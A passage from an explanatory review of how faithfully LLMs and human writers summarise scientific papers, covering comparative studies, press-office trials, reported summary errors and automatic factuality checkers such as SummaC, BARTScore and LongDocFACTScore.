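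When LLMs judged the SciNews summaries, the lead of human-written summaries over model-written ones on faithfulness rose from 0.26 points for the shortest third of papers to 0.57 for the longest third. The models' summaries were slightly more coherent than the human ones for the shortest papers but less coherent for the longest.

Better prompts narrowed the gap but did not close it. In a test on 120 documents from all five collections, human writers won 74% of comparisons on faithfulness when the models had only a one-sentence instruction, and 68% when they had detailed guidance. The figure fell to 65% when the model listed the main claims before writing, and to 64% when it corrected its own draft.

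### The source alone or outside knowledge

Annotators in this study checked each claim against the source first, but they could also rate a claim as faithful if it was common knowledge and they confirmed it in a reliable reference. Another part of the study shows how much this choice can matter.

Liu and colleagues ran four programs that split each summary into claims and used GPT-5.4 to decide whether the evidence supported each one. The evidence was normally the source document plus web pages. With this evidence, the human texts scored higher with all four programs, by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then repeated the check against the source alone.

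| Writer | SciNews | VISTA |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.689 | 0.798 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.752 | 0.748 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.748 | 0.743 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.751 | 0.731 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.729 | 0.726 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.724 | 0.721 |

People still scored higher than the models on VISTA but came last on SciNews, 0.052 below the models' average. With the web pages restored, the human score on SciNews rose to about the level of the other collections. Liu and colleagues conclude that the source-only check had penalised science writers for adding accurate background. They also argue that people usually add outside material deliberately to give context, while models more often make it up.

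The recovery fits this explanation but does not prove it. The human texts in SciNews are published news articles, so a web search might return the article itself or other coverage of the same study. Those pages would support the human text's claims, including any mistakes, while a model's new summary has no matching page online. The researchers describe no step to exclude these pages, and they did not have anyone check which additions were useful context and which were invented.

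The source-only results do not have this problem, so the human lead on VISTA is firmer evidence that people were more faithful. The scores are probably too low, because they imply that about a fifth of the claims in the human VISTA abstracts lack support. Some of those claims may be in the paper but not in the talk, and the checker may have been wrong about others.

The right standard depends on what a sentence is about. The table applies both to three possible summary sentences about the invented melatonin trial.

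| Summary sentence | Source alone | Source and outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| "Melatonin is a hormone that the body produces mainly at night." | Unsupported | Supported |
| "The trial enrolled 420 adults." | Contradiction | Contradiction, unless a web page repeats the mistake |
| "The trial showed that melatonin reduces jet lag." | Unsupported | Might pass if other trials have shown this |

A checker should compare sentences about what the researchers did or found only with the paper itself. A checker with web access might accept the claim about jet lag because it is true of melatonin, even though the trial never studied jet lag. Checking only against the paper also suits anyone who plans to cite it or extract its data. Outside knowledge is a better test for background that helps lay readers, since the paper may have had no reason to include that background. Most lay summaries contain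 both kinds of sentence, so a checker that applies one standard to the whole text will misjudge some of them.

Whether added information should count as an error also depends on the summariser's instructions. The prompt for SciNews invited the models to explain technical terms, while the prompts for the other four collections told them not to add information. It would therefore be unreasonable to mark every explanation in the SciNews summaries as an error.

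### Five abstracts of the same paper

In an appendix, Liu and colleagues gave the five models the full text of their own paper and asked each for an abstract of 100 to 200 words. They told the models to preserve quantitative details and not to go beyond the paper's contents. The paper was not yet public, so no model could have been trained on it. They then checked every claim and listed eight errors.

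| Model | In the generated abstract | In the paper, according to its authors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Claude had the smallest gap to the human summaries | GPT had the smallest gap |
| GPT-5.4 | The study controlled for verbosity bias | It controlled for position bias, by shuffling the summaries |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cohen's kappa measured agreement | Krippendorff's alpha did |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Eight linguistic metrics | Seven |
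| Gemini 3.1 Pro | A program called FactCheck | FaStFact |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Self-preference mainly raises scores for informativeness and faithfulness | It raises scores for coherence and conciseness |
| Qwen3.5 | The gap was largest with the program SAFE, at 0.08 to 0.13 | No such figure for any single program |
| Kimi K2.5 | GPT and Claude had the most similar style | No pair of models named as most similar |

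All five abstracts correctly reported the main conclusion, that human writers did better on informativeness and faithfulness. The errors were in details that a reader would have no reason to question. For example, GPT-5.4's abstract included a made-up control and a made-up method for it, "output-length normalization".

The second Gemini error is debatable. The paper includes scores with and without each model's ratings of its own summaries. Including those ratings cut the human lead by an average of 0.14 points on faithfulness, compared with 0.08 on coherence and 0.07 on conciseness. Gemini was therefore right about faithfulness, though not about informativeness, where the cut was 0.06. Liu and colleagues emphasise coherence and conciseness because those were the only measures on which some leads reversed. So even authors checking a summary of their own paper can mark a claim wrong when their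 table partly supports it.

The researchers did not publish a similar check of their own abstract. The abstract describes human summaries as more reliable "particularly for claims involving reasoning or synthesis", but the paper reports factuality scores by program, collection and language, not by type of claim. GPT-5.4 and Kimi both repeated the abstract's statement, but the list of errors does not include either instance.

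This is one paper, and its authors had an interest in finding mistakes. Still, it is a rare claim-by-claim check of how leading models from 2026 summarise a full paper. All five models made at least one error in a summary of fewer than 200 words.

### Headache specialists and three models

*Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison between experts and models in medicine. Ten specialists from the United States and Canada each answered one clinical question, such as how to treat cluster headache, in 200 to 300 words with references. Claude Sonnet (version not given), GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 answered the same ten questions in early 2025. Software searched the medical database PubMed for each model, and the model then picked out relevant abstracts, summarised them and combined the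 summaries.

Each specialist then rated the four answers to each of five questions written by colleagues, without knowing who had written each answer. This gave 200 assessments of 40 answers. For correctness, each answer started with 10 points and lost one for every flaw, such as fabricated content, a misreading of the literature or an invented citation. Completeness and conciseness were scored the same way, while usefulness was a general rating.

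| Writer | Correctness | Completeness | Conciseness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 9.14 | 8.86 | 9.52 | 8.14 |
| Sonnet | 9.12 | 8.40 | 9.52 | 7.34 |
| GPT-4o | 8.16 | 8.26 | 8.76 | 6.60 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.56 | 7.86 | 8.48 | 6.12 |

Sonnet nearly tied with the specialists on correctness. So with good retrieval, a model from early 2025 could write short clinical answers with about as few flaws, as judged by experts, as their colleagues' answers. The specialists still preferred the human answer in 26 of 50 comparisons, about twice the number expected by chance with four answers to choose from. They also identified the human author 64% of the time.

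The scores were equal, but the flaws differed. The specialists lost only 0.18 points on average for misreading the literature. Sonnet lost 0.3 points for fabricated content and none for invented citations, which leaves about 0.58 for misreading if these three kinds of flaw account for all its lost points. Raters deducted more for fabricated content in the human answers than in Sonnet's, possibly because experts sometimes wrote from experience without giving a reference, which a blinded colleague cannot always tell from invention.

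The sample is too small to establish that Sonnet and the specialists are equally correct. The published averages and variances imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference between them that runs from about 0.6 points in the specialists' favour to about 0.6 in Sonnet's. Since the specialists lost only 0.86 points in total, a difference of 0.6 in either direction would be relatively large. The true uncertainty is greater, because the calculation treats 50 ratings as independent when they cover only ten texts by each kind of author. The results are also weak evidence about other specialties, because all ten questions were about headaches.

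The scores do not measure faithfulness to a particular paper either, since each answer draws on several abstracts and the raters used their own knowledge. One specialist commented that the AI answers quoted their sources accurately but repeated incorrect information from poor ones. Others noticed doses that researchers had tried in trials but that doctors don't use. Both problems would pass a check against the cited abstracts. The result differs from the comparison with *NEJM Journal Watch* described above, where the LLMs generalised far more than the experts did, but that study counted only broad wording, not errors in general.

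### One-sentence summaries

Expert writers may differ from models most when space is short. In *Not too long do read*, Lyu and Ke (2025) collected 35,626 notes that researchers had added to the reference lists of some review articles, each explaining in a sentence or so why a paper matters. They also collected the papers' abstracts and had five open models, including Llama 4, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, write their own notes from them.

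The models reused more of the abstract's wording than the researchers did. On average, 46% of the words in the researchers' notes did not appear in the abstract, compared with 33% to 40% for the models. The models' sentences were also harder to read than the abstracts, and most were much longer than requested.

These are measures of wording, and Lyu and Ke did not count factual errors, but their examples illustrate the dispute over outside knowledge. For a paper on the genome of a gut bacterium, the researcher's note gives a count of 163 genes of one type. This number is not in the abstract, although the researcher may have taken it from the full paper. Gemma 3 had only the abstract to go on, and it called the genome the first complete sequence from a Gram-negative anaerobe, which the abstract does not claim. A check against the abstract would find both additions unsupported.

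The prompt may have encouraged Gemma's mistake. It contained five sample abstracts with researchers' notes. Two of the notes credited a paper with the first example or report of something. Two of the five also opened with reference numbers, such as "References 43 and 44 report". Llama 4 began its summary of the genome paper with "Reference 51", a number it had no way of obtaining. The models seem to have copied the form of the examples and made up the details, much as the fine-tuned systems described earlier learned to do.

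Lyu and Ke measure how much of each summary repeats the five examples, which they call a training set. Their figures for copying therefore don't cover text that the models memorised in pretraining. Between 4% and 13% of each model's summaries shared at least one three-word sequence with the examples, often perhaps by chance, since the examples include stock phrases such as "This paper presents a". For each model, at most about 1% of summaries shared more than a tenth of their sequences with the examples, but in the worst case a summary by DeepSeek-R1 consisted entirely of such sequences.

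Some output was about a different paper. Instead of summarizing a study of immune genes in sea urchins, Qwen3 wrote a long discussion of tropical cyclones and power cuts in Texas. The discussion is so specific that the software may have sent the model the wrong abstract, though a user would get the wrong summary whether the software or the model was at fault.

### A year of tests at *Science*

Press officers are held to a stricter standard than survey participants because journalists rely on what they send out. In December 2023, SciPak, the team that writes press summaries for *Science* and its sister journals, began testing whether ChatGPT Plus could do the work. The team concluded that ChatGPT Plus "did not meet SciPak's standards" (Eisenstadt, 2025, *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?*).

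Abigail Eisenstadt, who led the trial, described it to podcast host Mignon Fogarty in *What a ‘Science' magazine experiment says about the future of AI*. Each week for about a year, the writers nominated papers they had already covered, around 64 in all. ChatGPT summarised each paper using three prompts, ranging from a general request in lay language to the team's own template. The writer of the original press summary then scored the results from 1 to 5 on whether they would fit into the press package and how compelling they were. The average scores were between 2 and 3.

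ChatGPT did better with review articles than with research papers. It used "groundbreaking" so often that the team eventually told it to stop using the word. One summary was so inaccurate that a writer asked whether Eisenstadt had uploaded the right paper. Another mentioned bacteria in the brain. The interviews don't include enough detail to tell whether these were failed uploads or errors by the model.

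In The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science’s press team won’t be using AI to write releases*, Eisenstadt gives a clearer example. A study had found a correlation between higher body mass index in childhood and schizophrenia, but ChatGPT offered the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds". She said an editor would have to read the whole paper to catch the error, which would cancel out any time saved.

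The trial was neither blind nor independent, since the writers compared ChatGPT's work with their own while wondering what the technology meant for their jobs. Eisenstadt told The Last Word on Nothing that only someone who already knew the study would notice, for example, that a summary had omitted the sample size or that the subjects were mice. That is a good reason to use informed judges, but she could still have asked other informed readers to judge the summaries without telling them which were ChatGPT's. She also acknowledged to Fogarty that the prompts were basic and that the trial included no reasoning models. The scores measure how well a 2024 chatbot suited one press office, and they include style, so they cannot be converted into a rate of factual errors.

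### Overviews in an academic search engine

Some tools, such as Elsevier's Scopus AI, now summarise a whole page of search results. Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, tested such summaries in a social science search engine. For each of ten queries, such as "discrimination muslims", they had GPT-4o mini and the open model Llama 4 Scout each write one paragraph on the top five results. Three of the researchers compared every paragraph with the titles, abstracts and keywords of those results and agreed on a label.

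| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o mini added information that was not in the records, drew speculative links between results and the query, and left results out. One rater attributed one of these links to the prompt's instruction to relate each study to the query. Llama 4 Scout's most common error was citing a wrong or invented study number, which occurred in four overviews. This is serious in a search tool because readers use the number to find the study.

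A paragraph received a lower label if it had even one fault, including an omission. Five of GPT-4o mini's ten overviews were faulty, but with only ten queries, that result is consistent with a true rate from about 19% to 81%, and the difference between the models could be due to chance.

Schott and colleagues then had 30 social scientists and students use the search engine with and without GPT-4o mini's overviews. Fifteen preferred having the overviews, eight preferred not having them, and seven had no preference. They opened slightly fewer results when they had an overview, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the study gives no clear evidence that people stopped checking the original records.

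### Authors who find errors in their own papers

Authors can notice errors in summaries of their own papers that other readers would miss. Times Higher Education's *AI summary ‘trashed author’s work’ and took weeks to be corrected* (2025) reports a complaint by Madison Williams-Hoffman, a doctoral student who had studied radioactive particles from British atomic tests in Western Australia. In March 2025 she found that Elsevier had placed AI-generated questions and answers below the abstract of her paper. They gave the number of measurements as three, when there were 51. The system had apparently confused her methods with those of an earlier study she cited.

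Williams-Hoffman said she would dismiss a paper in her field that had analysed only three samples, so the error undermined the whole study. Elsevier had not told her about the feature, and she needed several weeks and many messages to get the error corrected. The publisher later removed the whole section. It told Times Higher Education that the feature was a short trial with human oversight, and that it had labelled the answers as AI-generated and linked them to their sources. Her colleague reported similar mistakes in an AI summary of his paper and never heard back from the journal.

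In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April 2026 to summarise a paper he had written. Claude's summary included the claim that poetry improves memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study of poems about environmental change from workshops with two community groups, and it neither measured memory nor contained the 27% figure. Claude also got the year of publication wrong.

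Illingworth does not say whether he gave Claude the paper's full text. If he supplied only a title, the model had to guess, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday, and the invented result is an error of recall. If Claude had the full text, the failure is much more serious. In his own use, Illingworth finds that newer models invent less but still overclaim, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause.

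One well-documented case is enough to prove that an error can happen in a real product, and it can show how the safeguards failed. Elsevier's labels and links did not stop a basic number from being wrong for weeks, and the author had no easy way to correct it. But single cases cannot be used to estimate an error rate, because people publicise striking errors and ignore ordinary successes. If a publisher's tool summarised 100,000 papers and made a serious error in one in 1,000, a hundred authors would have good reason to complain about their summaries, and the other 99,900 would have no reason to mention theirs. To estimate the rate, the publisher could choose papers at random and ask their authors to check the summaries and report the correct ones as well as the errors.

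## Automatic checks that compare each sentence with the paper

Authors and experts can check only a small fraction of the summaries people read, so researchers have written programs that score summaries. The simplest programs count the words a summary shares with the paper. Others use a neural network to check whether each sentence follows from the paper, to compare the answers both texts give to the same questions, or to calculate how probable the summary is given the paper. All of these programs are fast and inexpensive to run, but their scores are useful only if they fall when a summary contains an error.

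### Why word overlap misses errors

ROUGE gives every word the same weight, so it can miss a reversed result, as it missed the "not" in the sentence about Berlin. Suppose the reference summary of the invented melatonin trial reads "Participants on melatonin fell asleep 12 minutes sooner than those on the placebo." The table shows the ROUGE scores of a false version and a correct paraphrase, each compared with this sentence.

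| Summary sentence | Reference words found | Reference word pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| "Participants on melatonin fell asleep 12 minutes later than those on the placebo." | 92% | 83% |
| "The melatonin group took 12 minutes less to fall asleep than the placebo group." | 54% | 17% |

The false sentence scores much higher than the true one. Comparing the summary with the full paper instead of a reference doesn't help much, because a long paper contains most of the words that a false summary would use.

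### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates how likely the first is to entail the second, to contradict it, and to do neither. Developers train these models on large collections of sentence pairs that people have labelled. To check a summary, a program supplies the source as the first text and the summary as the second.

Early attempts gave a model the whole article and the whole summary at once, and did little better than guessing. In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) attribute this to the length of the texts, because the models had been trained on single sentences. In their example, the article doesn't support the last of the summary's three sentences, but the model gave a probability of 0.91 that the article entailed the whole summary. When they tested one article sentence against one summary sentence at a time, the model gave that last sentence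 a probability of at most 0.04.

FactCC, a checker from 2020, was trained in a way that avoids the mismatch. Its developers took sentences from news articles, altered them using rules such as inserting a "not", and trained a classifier to tell the altered sentences from harmless rewordings. This gave them a million examples without human labelling, but the errors in real summaries don't follow such rules. Laban and colleagues found that FactCC was right 76% of the time on its developers' own test set but only 58% to 63% on five others, where guessing would score 50%.

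Their own method, SummaC, uses an ordinary entailment model but gives it one source sentence and one summary sentence at a time. It does this for every possible pair and puts the entailment probabilities in a grid. The table illustrates this with made-up probabilities for a three-sentence summary of the melatonin abstract.

| Abstract sentence | "The trial lasted eight weeks." | "Among participants with a regular bedtime, those on melatonin fell asleep sooner." | "The trial enrolled 420 adults." |
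|---|---|---|---|
| 240 adults took melatonin or a placebo for eight weeks | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| With a regular bedtime, the melatonin group fell asleep 12 minutes sooner | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| No difference among the others | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Maximum** | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

SummaC takes the maximum of each column, because a summary sentence needs support from only one place in the source. It then averages the maxima: (0.97 + 0.98 + 0.03) ÷ 3 = 0.66. The low maximum in the last column also shows which sentence to distrust.

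Averaging the sentence scores can hide an error in a longer summary. If nine supported sentences score 0.97 and one false sentence scores 0.03, the average is still 0.88. Some later methods report the lowest sentence score instead, but then a good summary gets a low score if the entailment model wrongly gives one sentence a low score.

The problem is worse for checkers that give a whole text one score, such as HHEM, a small classifier. In *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025) found that HHEM caught 67% of the hallucinated answers to short questions but only 32% of the hallucinated summaries. They attributed the lower rate for summaries to the many correct sentences around each error. When they split the summaries into segments and rejected any summary with a low-scoring segment, they caught 54% of the hallucinated summaries but also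 rejected 31% of the accurate ones, up from 21%.

A second version of SummaC replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses all the scores in a column, so a single outlier has less effect. On six test sets, all made up of news summaries, it averaged 74.4%, compared with 72.1% for the simple version and 62.8% for FactCC.

Newer checkers use longer passages and more varied training. *Divide-Prompt-Refine* (2026) describes two of them, AlignScore and MiniCheck. AlignScore was trained on 4.7 million examples of seven tasks, including entailment and question answering, and compares each summary sentence with overlapping chunks of the source text, each about 350 tokens long. MiniCheck's developers trained it on examples written by GPT-4, each of which required checking several facts against several sentences, to prepare it for evidence spread across more than one sentence.

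### Question answering

A checker can also turn the summary into questions. Suppose the summary says that a trial enrolled 420 adults, but the paper says 240. One model picks out "420" and writes the question "How many adults did the trial enrol?" A second model answers it twice, once from the summary and once from the paper, and the program compares the answers. They differ, so the sentence fails the check.

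QuestEval (2021) generates questions from both the summary and the source. Questions from the summary expose claims that the source doesn't support, while questions from the source expose omissions, so a low score can mean that the summary is wrong or incomplete. QAFactEval (2022) is an attempt to improve on this kind of check.

The method suits names and numbers because it isolates them, but any of its three steps can go wrong. A program may treat "eight weeks" and "about two months" as different answers. The question may also leave out the detail that matters. If a summary omits the regular bedtime, a program might generate the question "How much sooner did participants on melatonin fall asleep?" The answer from both texts is then "12 minutes", so the check misses the overgeneralisation.

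On the news test sets, QuestEval averaged 69.4%, five points below the better version of SummaC. It was also slower, processing about 23 documents a minute compared with 433 for SummaC.

### Likelihood scores

BARTScore uses BART, the encoder-decoder system behind the trial summaries that Wallace and colleagues tested, but to score a text that already exists. It measures how probable BART finds the summary, using the log loss from training with its sign reversed and averaged over the words:

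BARTScore = [log P(word 1 | source) + log P(word 2 | source, word 1) + …] ÷ number of words

Scores are negative, and a score closer to zero is better. A summary can score well if BART would be likely to generate it, even if it contains false claims.

Suppose BART gives "sooner" a probability of 0.6 in the melatonin sentence and each of the other 12 words 0.5. The score is −0.68. If the summary wrongly has "later" instead, with a probability of 0.02, the score drops to −0.94. A correct paraphrase with less predictable words, each with a probability of 0.3, scores −1.20, which is lower than the false sentence's score.

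Results on news are consistent with this weakness. *LongDocFACTScore* (Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou, 2023) reproduces figures in which BARTScore correlated at 0.66 with human judgements on summaries of CNN articles, which tend to stay close to the article's wording. The correlation was 0.01 on one-sentence BBC summaries, which reword much more. The two collections differ in other ways too, so rewording may not be the only cause.

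### Checking a long paper

Like the early summarisers, these checkers could process only part of a long paper. BARTScore is restricted to BART's limit of 1,024 tokens, which is about a third of the average PubMed article (3,209 tokens) and a sixth of the average arXiv paper (6,515 tokens) in the data Bishop and colleagues used. When a summary sentence correctly reports a result from near the end of a paper, its score therefore doesn't take the supporting passage into account.

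LongDocFACTScore is a way to apply BARTScore, or another score, to a paper of any length. It first splits the paper and the summary into sentences and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each summary sentence, it finds the three paper sentences with the most similar embeddings and adds the sentence before and after each one. This produces three short passages. The program scores the summary sentence against each passage, keeps the best score, and averages the results over the whole summary:

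LongDocFACTScore = (1 ÷ J) × the sum, over all summary sentences j, of max[m(j,1), m(j,2), m(j,3)]

Here J is the number of sentences in the summary. The term m(j,1) is the BARTScore of sentence j given the passage most similar to it, m(j,2) is its score given the next most similar passage, and so on. The table shows the calculation for an invented summary of three sentences.

| Summary sentence | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 | Best |
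|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1.2 | −2.5 | −3.0 | −1.2 |
| Second | −3.4 | −2.0 | −2.8 | −2.0 |
| Third | −4.0 | −3.7 | −4.4 | −3.7 |

The summary's score is (−1.2 − 2.0 − 3.7) ÷ 3 = −2.3. The method keeps more than one candidate passage because the most similar passage is not always the best one, as with the second sentence here.

Choosing passages first is also faster than scoring every sentence in the papers. Bishop and colleagues took 8 seconds instead of 134 to score 15 summaries.

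But a search by similarity can miss the evidence. Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C (2026), in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs*, tested one on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims in which annotators have marked the sentences of an abstract that support or contradict each claim. Their search, which combined embeddings with shared words, put at least one marked sentence in its top three for 84% of the claims and in its top five for 94%. These shares would probably be lower for a full paper, which has many more sentences than an abstract. Adding the neighbouring sentences, as LongDocFACTScore does, should recover some of the missed evidence.

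### Agreement with experts

To test the scores on research papers, Bishop and colleagues built a collection called LongSciVerify. They took 15 biomedical articles from PubMed and 15 papers, mostly in physics, from arXiv, and had three abstractive systems summarise each one, which gave 90 summaries. Six experts, three for each source, judged the summaries without knowing which system had written each one. The PubMed experts were clinicians or in the final years of their training, and the arXiv experts had at least a first degree in a physical science.

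The experts read only excerpts of the papers. For each summary, the researchers drew three sentences at random and showed each one beside the two most similar passages of the paper, again chosen by embeddings. The expert decided whether the passages entailed the sentence. Agreement on single sentences was good for PubMed (alpha 0.76) and weaker for arXiv (0.54).

Bishop and colleagues then compared the ranking of the summaries by the experts with the ranking by each program, using Kendall's tau. Leaving ties aside, it is

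tau = (pairs of summaries in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A tau of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. A tau of 0.61 means that the program and the experts put about 80% of pairs in the same order. The table also gives results for 40 summaries from LongEval, a collection by Krishna and colleagues in which experts judged clauses against the whole article.

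| Score | LongSciVerify, PubMed | LongSciVerify, arXiv | LongEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE, single words | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| ROUGE, word pairs | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| BERTScore | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| FactCC | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.14 |
| QuestEval | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| BARTScore | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| LongDocFACTScore | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.29 |

FactCC's scores were useless on research papers. QuestEval did about as well as counting word pairs, despite taking 160 times as long as BARTScore. LongDocFACTScore was clearly better than BARTScore, and the number of passages it compared with each sentence made little difference. Over both LongSciVerify collections, tau was 0.605 with one passage, 0.610 with three and 0.575 with every sentence in the paper. Most of the gain therefore came from scoring one sentence at a time against short passages from anywhere in the text.

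LongDocFACTScore's advantage nearly disappeared on LongEval, where its correlation was 0.29, compared with 0.26 for shared word pairs. With 40 summaries, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of at least 0.1 in either direction about a third of the time.

One possible reason is that the LongSciVerify experts and the program both judged sentences against passages that a computer had picked for similarity. If the search missed a passage that contradicted the summary, neither would consider it, and they would agree. The LongEval experts could find that passage in the article.

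A later comparison fits this explanation. Zhong and Litman (2025), in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, ran newer checkers on the same collections.

| Checker | LongSciVerify, PubMed | LongSciVerify, arXiv | LongEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongDocFACTScore | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| InFusE | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| AlignScore | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| MiniCheck, small version, by sentence | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
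| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

The last two can process a whole article at once. They agreed no better than the others with experts who saw selected passages, but much better with experts who saw the whole article. InFusE, which ranks source sentences by how strongly they entail the summary sentence, did worse on LongEval, as did AlignScore, which compares a sentence with one chunk of the source at a time.

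The evidence is still indirect. AlignScore covers every chunk of the paper, so a poor choice of passages can't explain its drop, but it can't combine evidence from distant chunks. The summaries in LongEval came from different systems, and LongSciVerify's experts judged only three sentences of each summary, while the programs scored every sentence. Researchers could settle the question by asking experts to judge the LongSciVerify sentences again with the full papers in front of them.

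### A figure from the wrong study

An example Bishop and colleagues use to illustrate their method shows a more basic problem. The summarized paper is about fimH, a gene that helps the bacterium *E. coli* attach to the urinary tract. According to one summary sentence, the gene "was detected in 98%" of the *E. coli* isolates from urinary infections. One of the two passages beside the sentence contains that figure, and the expert marked the sentence as entailed.

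The 98% comes from the discussion section of *The FimH Gene in Uropathogenic Escherichia coli Strains Isolated From Patients*, where Hojati, Zamanzad and colleagues (2015) compare their result with those of other researchers. They attribute the figure to Watts and colleagues. They themselves found the gene in 130 of 140 isolates, which they give as 92.8%. In the passage that the expert saw, the sentence with the 98% figure begins with "in another study".

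The label is defensible under the instructions, because the expert was asked to judge the sentence against the passage, and the passage entails that someone detected the gene in 98% of such isolates. But a reader of the summary will take 98% as the summarised paper's own finding. This misattribution is the same error as crediting the melatonin trial with an earlier trial's 30 minutes.

Sentence-level checking fails to flag the claim for two reasons. The search for similar passages ranks the sentence from the discussion higher because it has the same number and nearly the same wording. Taking the maximum score then discards the evidence against the claim. The table gives invented probabilities for an entailment model.

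| Sentence in the paper | Entailment | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| The authors found the gene in 130 of their isolates (92.8%) | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| In another study, Watts and colleagues found it in 98% | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| **What a check that keeps the best entailment score uses** | 0.96 | Nothing |

The model gives the summary sentence a high contradiction score against the paper's own result, but the program still accepts the sentence because it requires only one supporting sentence from the paper. Rejecting every sentence with a high contradiction score would catch this error. It would also reject correct sentences whenever a paper cites a study that reached a different result, as most discussion sections do.

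Entailment models can also mistake a reported statement for a fact. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) gives an everyday example in which a sales associate accuses a girl of stealing, and the entailment model inferred that she stole. Models can also treat an event that people only expected as one that happened. With a research paper, the equivalent error would be to accept a hypothesis or an aim as a finding, as in the summary that turned the aim of the raloxifene study into a result.

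The error can also affect the test itself. If the experts' labels count the 98% as supported, a program that makes the same mistake will agree with them more than one that catches it. It is unknown how many of LongSciVerify's labels have this problem. A program could avoid some of these errors by using argumentative zoning to identify the authors' own results and checking claims about findings only against those.

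### Entailment scores for clinical trial summaries

*Faithful by Design* (Williams, July 2026) applied an entailment model to summaries by recent LLMs on a larger scale. Williams selected 200 completed trials in cancer, mental health and type 2 diabetes from the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised every trial separately for doctors, patients and health insurers, producing 1,800 summaries. The prompts told the models to use only the registry record, including its outcome results, and to acknowledge missing data.

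A small entailment model then estimated the probability that the trial record entailed each summary sentence. The average was 0.160 for GPT-4o, 0.165 for Claude and 0.251 for Gemini. Williams concludes that the record only weakly supports most of the sentences.

The low scores may be due more to the entailment model than to the summaries. Williams gave the model the whole record as the first text, an arrangement that Laban and colleagues found unreliable for long documents. Scores for human-written summaries of the same trials would provide a baseline for judging the 0.16.

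Williams also had one person rate 51 summaries on six qualities, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Unsupported claims had the lowest average rating, 1.55, so by this measure they were the most serious problem. The entailment score had a modest correlation of 0.30 with the overall ratings but −0.06 with the ratings for unsupported claims. With 51 summaries, the true correlation for unsupported claims could plausibly be between about −0.33 and 0.22, so the score may be weakly related to those ratings, but not closely enough to be a useful detector.

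The entailment score couldn't separate invented claims from supported sentences. Williams says this is because an invented claim can be plausible and consistent with the record, and so receive a normal score. But a model that measured entailment correctly would give such a claim a low score, because the record doesn't establish it. More likely, the model also gave low scores to many supported sentences, particularly reworded ones.

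The correlation between the contradiction score and the ratings for balanced reporting supports the same conclusion. It was positive, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.66, but a working check should produce a negative correlation because a higher rating means a more faithful summary.

In the study's main experiment, Williams added up to ten related research abstracts to each prompt. The average entailment score rose by 0.0125, a statistically significant change because there were 1,800 pairs of summaries to compare. Since the score is unrelated to unsupported claims, the rise does not show whether the number of such claims fell.

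In November 2026, Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues tested a somewhat larger entailment model on 2,035 scientific claims, each paired with one source text. The model labelled 74% of the claims from SciFact correctly, but only 27% of those from CliniFact, a collection about clinical research. It classified 697 of the 1,587 CliniFact claims as contradicted by their source texts, though none of them were.

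Their program scored each claim against five source sentences, added up the entailment scores and the contradiction scores separately, and compared the two totals. It left out the probability of "neither" so that four irrelevant sentences couldn't outweigh one relevant sentence. For one CliniFact claim, the model put 97% of its probability on "neither", which was the correct answer. The remaining 3% was split 55 to 45 in favour of entailment, so the program labelled the claim as supported.

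The program mislabelled 978 of the 1,025 claims for which the source had too little evidence. In 62% of those errors, the entailment model had given the right answer a probability above 90%, so much of the failure came from how the program combined the scores, not from the model. This category matters most for summaries because it includes information that a summary adds and the paper doesn't contain. The SciFact portion of the test had no such claims, so the 74% result is higher than it would be on real summaries. Three small LLMs given the same five sentences labelled 79% to 84% of the CliniFact claims correctly.

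### Numbers, scattered evidence, conditions and rewording

Numbers are hard for entailment models because two sentences with different numbers are otherwise nearly identical. *UniBuc at SemEval-2024 Task 2* describes a system entered in a 2024 competition on clinical trials. The system was a prompted language model, not a trained entailment classifier, but it had the same task. It accepted a claim that a trial had a 30-day treatment cycle when the trial record gave 21 days. When the researchers varied the number in the claim, the system also accepted 28 and 31 but rejected the other values they tried between 26 and 34, perhaps because 28, 30 and 31 days are common lengths of a month. When they varied the number in the trial record instead, the system accepted the claim every time, even if the new number made no sense.

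The check was good at classifying claims with contradictory numbers (F1 of 0.91) but much worse on claims that correctly restated a number in other words (0.54). A check like this might wrongly reject "half of the 240 participants" when the paper gives the number as 120.

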